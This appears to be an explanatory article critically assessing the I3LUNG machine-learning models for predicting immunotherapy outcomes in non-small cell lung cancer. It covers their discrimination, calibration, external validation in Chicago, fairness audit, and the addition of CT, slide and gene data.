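For 24-month survival, the model ranked a survivor above a non-survivor about three-quarters of the time. For overall survival, the Cox model had a C-index of 0.66 (0.62–0.70), so it put about a third of comparable pairs of patients in the wrong order. These scores are clearly better than chance but too low for a doctor to rely on the forecast alone for any one patient.

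The highest test-set AUC was 0.77, from a model trained only on patients who received immunotherapy as their first treatment for metastatic disease. The researchers ran many analyses, and the test group had at most 181 people, so the higher AUC may not mean that the model works better in such patients.

The deep-learning model can pick up more complicated patterns than logistic regression, but it did no better overall. Its lead at 6 months is well within the margin of error. The nine variables probably limit accuracy, because they contain little information about what the immune cells in the tumour are doing, and a more complex algorithm can't make up for that.

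The Cox model's C-index was slightly higher in the test set than in cross-validation, where it was 0.64, so there is no sign that the model overfitted the training data. Overfitting is less of a risk with nine variables and 1,550 patients than with the thousands of features that software extracts from a scan.

### What a held-out set from the same hospitals can show

Prelaj and colleagues call the test set "independent". In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) consider that word a misnomer for a randomly held-out part of a data set, even when no patient appears in both parts, because all the data come from the same source. The I3LUNG researchers also cleaned everyone's records together, going back to the hospitals in three rounds to correct wrong entries and fill in missing ones. A tool in daily use would have to work with messier records.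 The test set measures how well the models forecast outcomes for other patients treated at these five hospitals in the same years, with data of the same quality.

Another weakness is the small test set. Collins and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from the records of 20,207 trauma patients, trained models on 70% of each sample to predict death, and tested them on the other 30%. With small samples, the test scores varied widely and tended to be lower than those of a model trained on all the data. In I3LUNG, the confidence interval for the score at predicting 24-month survival runs from 0.67 (mediocre) to 0.81 (good). *Tutorial*, a guide to prediction research on blood clots, advises against testing a model on fewer than 100 events, meaning cases of the outcome it predicts. The disease-control analysis just meets this minimum, with 104 patients whose cancer progressed. The 6-month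 analysis probably falls short, since half of the test patients lived longer than a year.

Collins and colleagues prefer to train on all available patients and cross-validate by leaving out one hospital at a time, which also shows how much performance varies between hospitals. I3LUNG also cross-validated this way, but the researchers used the scores to choose among models, so it was reasonable to hold out some patients for testing, even though this left fewer for training.

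The scores in the table also measure only ranking, not calibration, which is whether about 60 in 100 patients survive when the model gives each a 60% chance. Calibration would matter to a patient whose doctor tells them their predicted chance. Collins and colleagues think tested models are more likely to be poorly calibrated than to rank patients poorly. Prelaj and colleagues say a prospective study with predefined calibration will be essential.

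### The comparison with single markers

The researchers compared how well the model and each of four markers predicted survival to 24 months, using only test patients who had a recorded value for that marker. The model's AUC varies a little from row to row because each row covers a different group of patients.

| Marker | AUC of the marker alone | AUC of the clinical-and-blood model in the same patients |
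|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| LDH | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| ECOG performance status | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| NLR | 0.66 | 0.76 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The deep-learning model led by similar margins. According to the paper's text, that model used only clinical and blood data, but the legend of the matching figure suggests it also used CT scans where available.

All four markers are inputs to the model. A model that combines NLR with eight other variables should forecast better than NLR alone, unless the other eight are useless or the training went badly. NLR, the best single marker, reaches 0.66 alone, and the other eight variables together add 0.10. The comparison confirms that several weak signals together are better than one, as EPSILoN and similar scores had already suggested. It doesn't measure how much machine learning adds, which would require comparing the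 model with a simple points score built from the same variables, or with performance status and NLR combined.

Part of the model's lead also comes from its finer scale. It can give every patient a different score, whereas performance status puts most patients in one of three groups. Ties between patients in the same group pull a coarse marker's AUC towards 0.5.

Prelaj and colleagues acknowledge that the model's lead in AUC was not consistent across the other metrics. Most of those metrics depend on a cut-off, so a marker that leans heavily towards one answer can beat a better model on specificity or accuracy. Suppose that 65 of 100 patients die within two years, and a useless marker labels all 100 as likely to die. Its accuracy is 65%, and its specificity is 1.0 because it never mistakes a patient who dies for a survivor. But it identifies none of the survivors, so its sensitivity is 0,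 and its AUC is 0.5. In a patient-by-patient comparison within cross-validation, the researchers found that the model's correct answers were more evenly divided between long and short survivors than those of the single markers. Still, doctors would have to use some cut-off to make decisions, and a better AUC doesn't guarantee better decisions there.

The study compared two models with four markers on three yes-or-no outcomes, which makes 24 tests. Even if there were no real differences, about one of these tests would be expected to reach significance by chance. The researchers did not correct for this, and they describe their pairwise comparisons as a source of hypotheses. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.21 over PD-L1, but it could more easily explain some of the smaller gaps.

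### LIPI and the three risk groups

LIPI is a stronger baseline than a single marker because it combines two, LDH and a ratio similar to NLR. It could be calculated for 141 of the test patients. The Cox model had a C-index of 0.65 (0.60–0.70), the deep-learning survival model 0.63 (0.58–0.68), and LIPI 0.55 (0.50–0.60).

That is a poor score for an index with a solid record. *Prognostic value of lung immune prognostic index in non-small cell lung cancer* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) pooled 21 studies with 9,010 patients on checkpoint inhibitors. Patients with the worst LIPI score had 3.8 times the hazard of death of those with the best. Both findings can be true because LIPI has only three possible values. If half of patients scored 0, 35% scored 1 and 15% scored 2, the two patients in about 40% of all pairs would have the same score. LIPI can identify a small group with a very bad outlook,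 but it can't rank patients within each group.

The researchers also sorted the same 141 patients into thirds by predicted risk. The table gives the median survival of each third in months.

| Predicted risk | Cox model | Deep-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.1 | 24.1 |
| Intermediate | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| High | 4.7 | 5.7 |

With the Cox model, survival in the low-risk third differed significantly from survival in each of the other two, but the intermediate and high-risk thirds did not differ significantly from each other. The deep-learning model separated the high-risk third from the other two but did not significantly separate the low-risk third from the intermediate one. LIPI distinguished only its best group from its worst.

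Each third has only about 47 patients, so a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance. In the full test set of 273 patients, the Cox model separated all three groups. LIPI's groups are not equal thirds, and if one was very small, a difference between them was less likely to reach significance.

Older hand-made scores have produced a similar spread. Median survival in the three EPSILoN groups was 24.5, 8.9 and 3.4 months. When Mezquita and colleagues introduced LIPI, its groups had medians of 34, 10 and 3 months, according to the review *Prognostic models for immunotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer*. These results come from different patients, so they can't be used to rank the scores. All the EPSILoN patients had received earlier treatment, and only 12% were in the best group. The I3LUNG model put a third of its patients in a group that did about as well, which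 would be more useful in a clinic, but the I3LUNG patients also lived longer overall.

LIPI may not be the strongest of the simple scores either. *Association of the advanced lung cancer inflammation index (ALI)* compared several of them in patients with advanced NSCLC. ALI, which combines body mass index, the blood protein albumin and NLR, did about as well as EPSILoN, and its link with survival was numerically stronger than LIPI's. Those links were weak or absent in patients who also had chemotherapy, as 41% of the I3LUNG test patients did. Comparing the new model directly with EPSILoN or ALI in the I3LUNG test set would be a better test of its value than the comparison with LIPI. So would a direct comparison with SCORPIO and LORIS, two other models based largely on routine data. Prelaj and colleagues compare their model with those two only through published figures.

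### Why PD-L1 scored so low

PD-L1's AUC of 0.53 is barely better than chance, but PD-L1 separates patients fairly well when they all get the same drug. In the KEYNOTE-001 trial, everyone received pembrolizumab alone. Tumours shrank in 45.2% of patients with PD-L1 of 50% or more, 16.5% of those with 1–49% and 10.7% of those below 1%, according to *Novel Biomarkers for Personalized Cancer Immunotherapy*. Among patients who had already had another treatment, 25.0%, 12.6% and 3.5% of the same three groups were alive after five years, according to *First-Line Immune-Checkpoint Inhibitors in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*.

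In ordinary care, doctors usually add chemotherapy when PD-L1 is below 50%, which changes the outcome. For example, two-year survival on immunotherapy alone might be 50% for patients with high PD-L1 and 30% for the rest. If chemotherapy raised the second group's survival to 45%, a researcher who later looked at the records would see 50% against 45% and conclude that PD-L1 barely matters, even though doctors had used it to identify correctly who needed the extra drugs.

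Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) studied this problem with simulated patients in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*. In their main scenario, half of the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of a bad outcome, and those at higher risk were more likely to get it. This narrowed the gap in risk between high-risk and low-risk patients, so the prediction model appeared to rank them less well than it would have if nobody had been treated. Unlike I3LUNG's, their model was meant to predict outcomes without treatment, but the same mechanism would lower PD-L1's score. It would affect NLR and LDH much less, because doctors don't normally use those to decide between immunotherapy alone and the combination.

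Chemotherapy also makes PD-L1 a weaker predictor because it kills cancer cells whatever their PD-L1 level. The review *Single-cell RNA sequencing in cancer research* notes that PD-L1 predicts less well when doctors combine immunotherapy with other treatments. In *Context-dependent value of HLA class I diversity*, PD-L1 had an AUC of only 0.56 for tumour response among patients who all received the combination.

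However, treatment choice can't explain the whole gap. In the I3LUNG test set, 161 patients had immunotherapy alone and only 66 had a recorded PD-L1 score of 50% or more, so at least 95 of the 161 had no recorded high score. Many of these patients were probably on a second or later treatment. So doctors had only partly sorted patients by PD-L1, and a strong marker of survival should still have scored well above 0.53.

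A fairer test would compare the model with PD-L1 among patients who all had immunotherapy alone as their first treatment. Even that test would compare tools with different uses. Doctors use PD-L1 to judge whether a patient can do without chemotherapy, and a marker can be good for that but poor at predicting who will be alive in two years. In the I3LUNG test set, the clinical-and-blood model was better than PD-L1 at predicting survival.

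## Results at an outside hospital and across patient groups

Prelaj and colleagues applied the clinical-and-blood models, without adjusting them, to the 251 Chicago patients they had kept out of training. The table gives the AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Chicago patients | Logistic regression or random forest | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at 24 months | 190 | 0.60 (0.52–0.68) | 0.63 (0.55–0.71) |
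| Alive at 6 months | 240 | 0.64 (0.56–0.72) | 0.72 (0.64–0.80) |
| Disease control | 251 | 0.55 (0.48–0.62) | 0.65 (0.58–0.72) |

In the test set, the simpler models (logistic regression or random forest) scored 0.74, 0.69 and 0.71 on the same three outcomes. For disease control in Chicago, the confidence interval includes 0.5, so the simpler model may have done no better than guessing. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that the drops at 24 months and for disease control are too large to be chance, while the drop at 6 months could easily be chance. The deep-learning model held up better, with the same 6-month score as in the test set and a disease-control score only 0.05 lower.

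The Cox model's C-index for overall survival barely changed, at 0.65 (0.60–0.70) compared with 0.66 in the test set, although the AUC for 24-month survival was 0.60. This may be because the C-index also counts pairs in which one patient died within months, so a model that identifies early deaths can score fairly well even if it predicts two-year survival poorly. Both kinds of model did better at 6 months than at 24 in Chicago, which fits this explanation.

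UChicago Medicine's announcement gives AUCs of 0.77 from the test set and 0.88 from cross-validation but omits the lower scores from the university's own patients. Garassino describes the framework in the announcement as "validated across diverse healthcare systems and populations", but the results from the one outside hospital are too weak to support that.

### How the Chicago patients differed

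| | Training set | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 12.4 months | 22.2 months |
| Women | 35% | 59% |
| Performance status 0 | 30% | 2% |
| Performance status 1 | 47% | 78% |
| Performance status 2 or worse | 13% | 18% |
| Current smokers | 35% | 16% |
| Adenocarcinoma, the commonest type of NSCLC | 65% | 82% |
| PD-L1 below 1% | 28% | 40% |
| Immunotherapy as first treatment for metastatic disease | 67% | 84% |
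| Immunotherapy with chemotherapy | 42% | 62% |
| Disease control | 56% | 57% |

Median survival was nearly twice as long among the Chicago patients as in the training set, although its confidence interval is wide (17.0 to 40.8 months). A larger share of the Chicago patients were on their first treatment for metastatic disease, and a larger share also had chemotherapy, which probably explains part of the difference. The share with disease control was almost the same in both groups.

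The strangest difference is that only six Chicago patients had a performance rating of 0, meaning fully active, even though the group as a whole lived much longer. Chicago's doctors may give a 0 less readily than doctors elsewhere. Prelaj and colleagues note that the rating depends on the clinician and perhaps on the institution. If the same person would get a 0 in Milan and a 1 in Chicago, the model will underestimate that person's chances in Chicago.

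The ratings also vary less in Chicago, so they are less useful for ranking patients there. A rating above 0 was one of the strongest signs of a poor outlook in the I3LUNG models. About 45% of pairs of rated patients in the training set include one patient rated 0 and one rated 1 or worse, compared with about 5% in Chicago. In the other 95% of Chicago pairs, the model can rank the patients only by its other inputs or by the difference between a 1 and a 2.

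### How a different mix of patients lowers the AUC

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that when patients are more alike, a model's estimates for them are too, and the AUC tends to fall. This can happen even if the model's estimates are exactly right for every patient.

Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of living two years, and these chances are correct at two hospitals that each treat 100 patients. Many of Hospital A's patients are in the 20% and 80% groups, while most of Hospital B's are in the 50% group.

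| Chance of living two years | Hospital A: survived / died | Hospital B: survived / died |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 / 8 | 8 / 2 |
| 50% | 10 / 10 | 40 / 40 |
| 20% | 8 / 32 | 2 / 8 |
| **AUC** | **0.79** | **0.61** |

Each hospital has 50 survivors and 50 non-survivors, which makes 2,500 pairs of a survivor and a non-survivor. At Hospital A, the model ranks the survivor higher in 1,664 pairs and ties in 612. At Hospital B, it ranks the survivor higher in 704 pairs and ties in 1,632, and nearly all of those ties are between two patients from the middle group. The AUC is 0.18 lower at Hospital B, although the disease and the model are the same.

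Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) produced the same effect in a simulation in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. When they reduced the spread of a single predictor by a quarter and kept its effect on the outcome the same, the median AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

### Whether patient mix explains the drop

Prelaj and colleagues think the drop in Chicago likely reflects differences in the patients, their treatment and their outcomes, which can lower an AUC even when the relationships the models learned still hold. The models may instead have learned relationships specific to the training hospitals.

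Several differences between the hospitals could explain this. The weight a model gives to PD-L1 depends on which patients also got chemotherapy, and Chicago used the combination much more often. Doctors may rate performance status differently, and hospitals may differ in how often they scan patients, which affects when they record progression. Even Chicago's more complete records could have hurt performance. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can do worse when a new site measures its inputs better than the original sites did.

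The deep-learning results suggest that patient mix is not the whole explanation. Both models used the same nine variables for the same 251 patients, but the deep-learning model scored 0.65 for disease control and the simpler one scored 0.55. If the patients had been too alike to rank, both models should have done badly. The confidence intervals overlap, so part of the gap may be chance, but the nine variables probably contained some information about response in Chicago that the simpler model weighted wrongly.

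Differences in patient mix and wrong model weights often occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original patients to 0.64 in outside patients. Adjusting for differences between the two groups raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike.

Nieboer and colleagues use two benchmarks to separate the causes. For the first, researchers use the model's probability for each patient at the new hospital to randomly simulate that patient's outcome at least 100 times. The AUC calculated from these simulated outcomes shows how well the model would do there if its probabilities were correct. At Hospital B, this would be 0.61. A real AUC of 0.61 would then point to patient mix, whereas 0.52 would mean that the model was wrong about those patients. For the second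 benchmark, researchers refit the model to the new hospital's data, using the same variables. If the refitted model ranks patients much better, the original coefficients do not suit that hospital.

The I3LUNG article reports neither benchmark for Chicago, but the clinical data are public, so other researchers should be able to calculate both. Nieboer and colleagues calculated both for a model that predicts death after brain injury, using 14 outside data sets. Incorrect coefficients had a substantial influence in at least eight.

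The steady C-index in Chicago also doesn't prove that the model's predictors had the same effect there. In another simulation by Nieboer and colleagues, the predictor had a weaker effect in the new patients, but those patients were more varied. The two changes cancelled out and the AUC stayed at 0.92, although a model with the right coefficient for the new patients would have reached 0.96.

The Chicago sample is small, like the test set. Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. Probably only the disease-control analysis reaches that minimum, with 109 patients whose cancer progressed.

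Even a much larger sample from Chicago would show only how the models perform at one hospital. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its AUC at a new site could be expected to be between 0.63 and 0.87. Chicago could be an unusually hard hospital for the I3LUNG models or a fairly typical one.

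### Calibration and the cut-off

A model's calibration can hold up at a new hospital even if its discrimination, the ranking that the AUC measures, gets worse. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that when a model predicts an outcome from its causes, a new mix of patients should change discrimination but not calibration. For example, hospitals A and B have different AUCs, but a patient with a predicted chance of 20% has a 20% chance at either one. If patient mix alone caused the drop in Chicago, the model's probabilities should still be about right there.

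This check would be useful, but its result could be hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam notes that calibration can also fail when hospitals differ in something the model leaves out, and the I3LUNG model leaves out treatment, which differed a lot. Some of the model's inputs, such as LDH, are also more signs of how far the cancer has progressed than causes of death. The evidence for the theory is limited too. Van Amsterdam found that AUCs varied about eight times as much among models that forecast heart disease as among those that diagnose it, as the theory predicts, but there were only 11 diagnostic models and no data on calibration.

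The model's predicted probabilities of 24-month survival were probably too low for Chicago's patients. Half of the patients it was trained on died within about a year, and its nine inputs probably don't fully explain why Chicago's patients lived longer. If Chicago's doctors give equally fit patients worse performance ratings than doctors elsewhere do, that would lower the probabilities further.

Probabilities that are too low also produce wrong labels, because Prelaj and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.5 everywhere. A patient with a predicted chance of 0.40 and a true chance of 0.55 would be labelled unlikely to reach two years.

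Researchers often correct such errors by recalibrating the model. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the usual formula. Applied to z, the sum that logistic regression converts into a probability, it is:

corrected z = α + β × z

The intercept, α, moves all the predictions up or down, and the slope, β, spreads them out or pulls them together. A model that needs no correction has α = 0 and β = 1. If β is below 1, the original predictions were too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%.

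Suppose a hospital re-fits only the intercept and gets α = 0.6. A predicted chance of 0.20 becomes 0.31, 0.40 becomes 0.55, and 0.70 becomes 0.81. With a cut-off of 0.5, the patient at 0.40 now gets the right label. But the patients' ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same. The hospital would get the same labels by keeping the old model and lowering the cut-off to about 0.35.

Re-fitting the intercept could thus make the probabilities in Chicago right on average, but neither that nor re-fitting the slope could raise the AUC of 0.55 for disease control. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia* reports that re-fitting the slope of a model that predicts infections in children with cancer did not change its C-statistic. The model still predicted 44% more infections than occurred. To improve how the model in Chicago ranks patients,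 researchers would have to re-estimate the weights of the individual variables or add new variables, such as treatment.

Prelaj and colleagues used logistic regression to re-fit the intercept separately for each of the five training hospitals, then compared sensitivity and specificity before and after re-fitting in each hospital's test patients. They did not do this for Chicago.

A hospital also needs outcomes from its own patients to recalibrate a model. For 24-month survival, those patients must have started treatment at least two years earlier, and treatment may have changed since. Van Calster and colleagues describe how the calibration of a model for deaths after heart surgery worsened over a decade in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the real rate was 4.1%, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when the real rate was 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady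 decline, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed the problem.

### The fairness audit

Prelaj and colleagues checked whether the models worked equally well for different groups. They compared hospitals and sexes in the test set, and sexes and self-reported races in Chicago. For yes-or-no outcomes they used equalized odds, which requires sensitivity and the false-positive rate to be the same in every group. To test a gap between two groups, they shuffled the group labels 1,000 times and counted how often a gap that large appeared by chance.

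The model's sensitivity for disease control was 0.96 at Metropolitan Hospital in Athens and 0.63 at the cancer institute in Milan, a significant difference (p = 0.037). In Milan, the model would have missed more than a third of the patients whose disease the treatment controlled. Sensitivity for 6-month survival was also 0.96 in Athens, significantly higher than at the other hospitals. False-positive rates did not differ significantly between hospitals. Neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate differed significantly between men and women.

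High sensitivity in Athens doesn't necessarily mean the model worked better there. If Athenian patients tend to get higher scores, more of them will be above 0.5 whether or not they respond. Re-fitting the intercept can reduce such differences. Prelaj and colleagues suspect uneven data quality and imbalances in the test set, and they traced much of the variation between hospitals to performance status. They also trained a model to predict which hospital a patient came from, and they take its poor performance as a sign of little hospital-specific bias.

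Chance may have played a part too. Five hospitals make ten pairs, so two rates and three outcomes allow 60 comparisons. About three of these would be significant by chance alone. Extreme results are also more likely in small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two types of clinical model across 156 patient groups, and the largest gap between them appeared in a group with substantial statistical uncertainty.

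Small groups can also hide real unfairness. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of patients an audit needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity at the usual significance level, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁/p₁ + v₂/p₂) / gap²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares of the sample. For each group, v is sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity), divided by the share of patients who are true responders. Suppose sensitivity for disease control were 0.80 in men and 0.70 in women. If 62% of patients had disease control, as in the test set, and there were equal numbers of each sex, an audit would need about 940 patients to detect this gap reliably. The I3LUNG test set has 175 men and 99 women, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.20. Finding no significant difference between the sexes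 is therefore weak evidence against a gap of 0.10, which would matter to patients.

Prelaj and colleagues report that the yes-or-no models performed equally across race and sex in Chicago. This means little for disease control, because random guessing would also give equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates in every group. The Cox model had a C-index of 0.68 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients, but the difference was not significant. The margin of error is ±0.05 for all 251 Chicago patients and must be wider for each racial group, so the model could still rank patients noticeably more accurately in either group. Prelaj and colleagues call for calibration that takes fairness into account, and for testing at each site, before doctors use the models.

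Detecting smaller gaps takes far more patients than most hospitals could supply. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clinical risk models, estimates that reliably detecting a gap of 0.05 in equalized odds takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients.

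## Adding scans, tissue slides and gene tests

Apart from PD-L1, the nine variables in the clinical-and-blood model contain little information about the tumour. A CT scan shows the tumour's size, shape and texture. A tissue slide shows which cells the tumour contains and how they are arranged, and a gene test detects some of its mutations. Prelaj and colleagues added these sources to the nine variables to see whether the forecasts would improve. They first used existing software to turn each scan and slide into a list of numbers.

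### From a CT scan to numbers

Software outlined the main lung tumour in three dimensions, and one trained radiologist corrected every outline. A senior radiologist reviewed the difficult cases. Using one person for the corrections removed differences between readers, but a hospital using the tool would rely on its own radiologists, who would draw the outlines a little differently. The outlines leave out metastases, so the CT data cover only one of a patient's tumours.

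The researchers then measured each tumour in two ways. The older is radiomics, in which software applies fixed formulas to the outlined part of the scan. *Integrating radiomics and real-world data to predict immune checkpoint inhibitor efficacy* (Provenzano, Favali and colleagues, 2025), from the same Milan cancer institute, lists the standard features: 14 for shape, 18 for the overall distribution of brightness, and 75 for texture, meaning how brightness varies between neighbouring points. I3LUNG used the same software, PyRadiomics, but extracted 1,400 features per outline, probably by also measuring filtered copies of each scan.

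Some radiomic features change a lot if the outline moves slightly. To find the stable ones, Prelaj and colleagues made ten randomly altered copies of each outline and measured the tumour again with each copy. They cite Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2019), who tested features in a similar way in *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation*. The small changes imitate what happens when several people outline the same tumour, as *A Novel Data Augmentation Method for Radiomics Analysis Using Image Perturbations* explains. The researchers gave each feature a score:

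IS = σ²_intra / σ²_inter

The top term, σ²_intra, is the feature's variance across different outlines of the same tumour, averaged over all tumours. The bottom term, σ²_inter, is its variance between patients, using the original outlines. A low ratio means that the feature differs much more between patients than between outlines. If a tumour's measured volume typically varies by 2 millilitres between outlines and 40 millilitres between patients, the ratio is 2² / 40², or 0.0025, which is very good. A texture feature that varies by 3 units between outlines and 4 between patients has a ratio of 3² / 4², or 0.56, so much of its variation comes from how the tumour was outlined.

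The researchers ranked the features by this ratio and went down the list, keeping each one only if it was not highly correlated with those already kept. This left 128 features. The ratio doesn't involve patients' outcomes, so choosing features this way can't by itself inflate a model's score. But the ratio accounts only for changes in the outline. Scans also differed in slice thickness, which ranged from 1 to 5 millimetres, and in whether the patient had received a contrast dye. The researchers found that feature values were different in the 138 of 896 scans taken without the dye, but leaving those scans out did not change the models' performance.

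The second way of measuring the tumour uses a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train once on a broad collection of data and others reuse for smaller tasks. The review *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* points out that labelling medical images is slow and expensive. Foundation models can learn from images without labels for the final task. *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers* (Pai, Bontempi and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that I3LUNG used. Its developers trained it on 11,467 lesions of many kinds from the CT scans of 2,312 patients. It learned to produce similar numbers for pairs of image patches around a lesion and different numbers for patches of background, without needing to know how long the patients lived.

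Prelaj and colleagues gave this network a cube of the scan, 50 millimetres on each side and centred on the main tumour. Tumours wider than that don't fit in the cube. The network returned more than 4,000 numbers per patient, none of which corresponds to anything a radiologist would recognise, such as volume.

Pai and colleagues had already tested how well such numbers predict survival in lung cancer. They trained a simple classifier on 291 patients and applied it to two outside groups of 420 and 133 patients. The AUCs for two-year survival were 0.64 and 0.65, the best among the methods they compared. A network trained from scratch reached only 0.52 in the smaller group. The classifier's predictions were also very stable across repeat scans of 26 patients. So the CT numbers seem to contain a small amount of real information about survival.

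### From a tissue slide to numbers

A digital tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into small square tiles. Prelaj and colleagues first rejected 64 slides with too little tissue, scratches, poor staining or similar faults, and flagged pen strokes and blurred areas on the rest. A separate model found the tumour, and the software took tiles only from there. It then adjusted the tiles' colours to even out differences in staining. Taking tiles only from the tumour may have discarded some immune cells around its edge, which could matter for immunotherapy.

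The tiles then went into Prov-GigaPath, a foundation model that Xu, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data*. The model's tile encoder turns each tile into a vector (a list of numbers), and its slide encoder combines all the tile vectors into one vector for the slide. The developers trained the model on 1.3 billion tiles from 171,189 slides, taken from more than 30,000 patients in a US hospital network. They trained the slide encoder by hiding parts of slides and having it fill them in.

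In the developers' own tests, Prov-GigaPath distinguished cancer subtypes well, with an average AUC of 0.90. It was much worse at detecting molecular features, with an AUC of 0.63 for five gene mutations in lung adenocarcinoma and 0.71 for tumour mutational burden. A pathologist can often recognise a subtype from the shape and arrangement of cells, but much of what determines the response to immunotherapy may not be visible on an ordinary stained slide.

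As a check, the researchers repeated their analysis with TITAN, a newer slide model that Ding, Wagner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A multimodal whole-slide foundation model for pathology*. TITAN's developers trained it on 335,645 slides and on pathologists' reports for many of them. It turns each slide into 768 numbers, and in the developers' tests it did better on average than Prov-GigaPath.

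### From a gene test to numbers

Gene tests were the simplest source to convert into numbers. The researchers coded KRAS, TP53 and STK11 separately, with 1 for a harmful mutation and 0 for none, and used one shared code for the four genes in the "driver" variable. They counted a mutation as harmful only if at least two of three public databases classified it that way.

Many results are missing, and the flags also leave out detail. Every harmful KRAS mutation gets the same value, even though different mutations may have different effects.

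### Early fusion

Prelaj and colleagues combined the sources in two main ways. In the first, early fusion, they joined a patient's numbers from all the sources into one row. The row might hold nine clinical and blood values, 128 radiomic features, hundreds of numbers from the slide and four gene flags. They then used LASSO to drop the features that seemed least useful, and trained a logistic regression or random forest on the rest. When they used the CT foundation model, they ran LASSO on its 4,000 or so numbers first.

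Because early fusion needs complete data, a model that used scans and slides could learn only from patients who had both. The researchers therefore compared each multimodal model with a "matched" clinical-and-blood model that used the same small group of patients. Comparing the multimodal models with the main model would not have separated the effect of adding images from the effect of changing the patients.

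### Intermediate fusion

The second method, intermediate fusion, can use every patient. Each source has its own encoder, a small neural network that converts its numbers into a vector of a standard length. A patient with clinical data and a CT scan has two vectors, and a patient who also has a slide has three. The model then takes a weighted average of however many there are:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_K h_K

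Here h₁ to h_K are the patient's vectors, z is the combined vector from which the model makes its forecast, and the a's are weights that add up to 1. The technique is called attention, and the version in I3LUNG comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. A further small network gives each vector a score s, and the weight follows from the scores:

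a_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

Suppose the clinical data score 1 and the scan and slide each score 0. The weights are then 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the slide is missing, the weights for the clinical data and scan become 0.73 and 0.27, and the model can still make a forecast.

During training, the software adjusts the encoders and the attention network to make this quantity as small as possible:

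L_total = L_primary + λ · L_reconstruction

L_primary measures how wrong the forecasts are. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a patient survived and the model had given survival a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. For overall survival, the researchers used a loss based on the Cox model.

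L_reconstruction measures how well the model can work out one source from another, such as the CT numbers from the clinical data. It is the average squared difference between the reconstructed and real numbers. The software calculates it only for pairs of sources that the patient has, because a reconstruction can't be checked against missing data. For example, if the real CT numbers were 0.2 and 0.5 and the model produced 0.3 and 0.1, the squared differences would be 0.01 and 0.16, and the loss would be their average, 0.085.

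The number λ sets how much reconstruction counts. With λ at 0.5, the example patient who survived after a survival forecast of 0.8 would add 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.085, or about 0.27, to the total. With λ at 0, the model would learn only to forecast. With a very large λ, the model would learn to reproduce details of scans and slides that have nothing to do with survival.

The reconstruction term is meant to make the vectors from different sources compatible, so that the model works with whichever are present. It can't replace a missing scan, because anything the model infers about a scan from the nine clinical and blood variables was already in those variables.

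### Large gains in cross-validation

With early fusion, adding scans and slides appeared to help a great deal. The table gives AUCs from cross-validation, and each row compares two models on the same patients.

| Patients | Outcome | Clinical and blood data only | With added sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | Alive at 24 months | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Main analysis | Disease control | 0.63 | 0.77 |
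| First treatment for metastatic disease | Alive at 24 months | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| First treatment for metastatic disease | Disease control | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Immunotherapy alone | Alive at 24 months | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Immunotherapy alone | Disease control | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| PD-L1 of 50% or more | Alive at 6 months | 0.61 | 0.89 |

All these differences were statistically significant. In patients on their first treatment for metastatic disease, adding CT and slide data also raised the C-index for overall survival from 0.63 to 0.74. The numbers from the CT foundation model contributed more than any other individual source.

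The gains were larger in the narrower groups of patients than in the main analysis, perhaps because patterns in scans are easier to learn when all the patients had similar treatment. But narrower groups are also smaller, and a model with hundreds of inputs can more easily fit chance patterns in a small group.

### The gains did not hold up reliably

Prelaj and colleagues report that the improvements did not consistently appear in the test set. In Chicago, only some did. The researchers conclude that the benefit of adding images remains uncertain.

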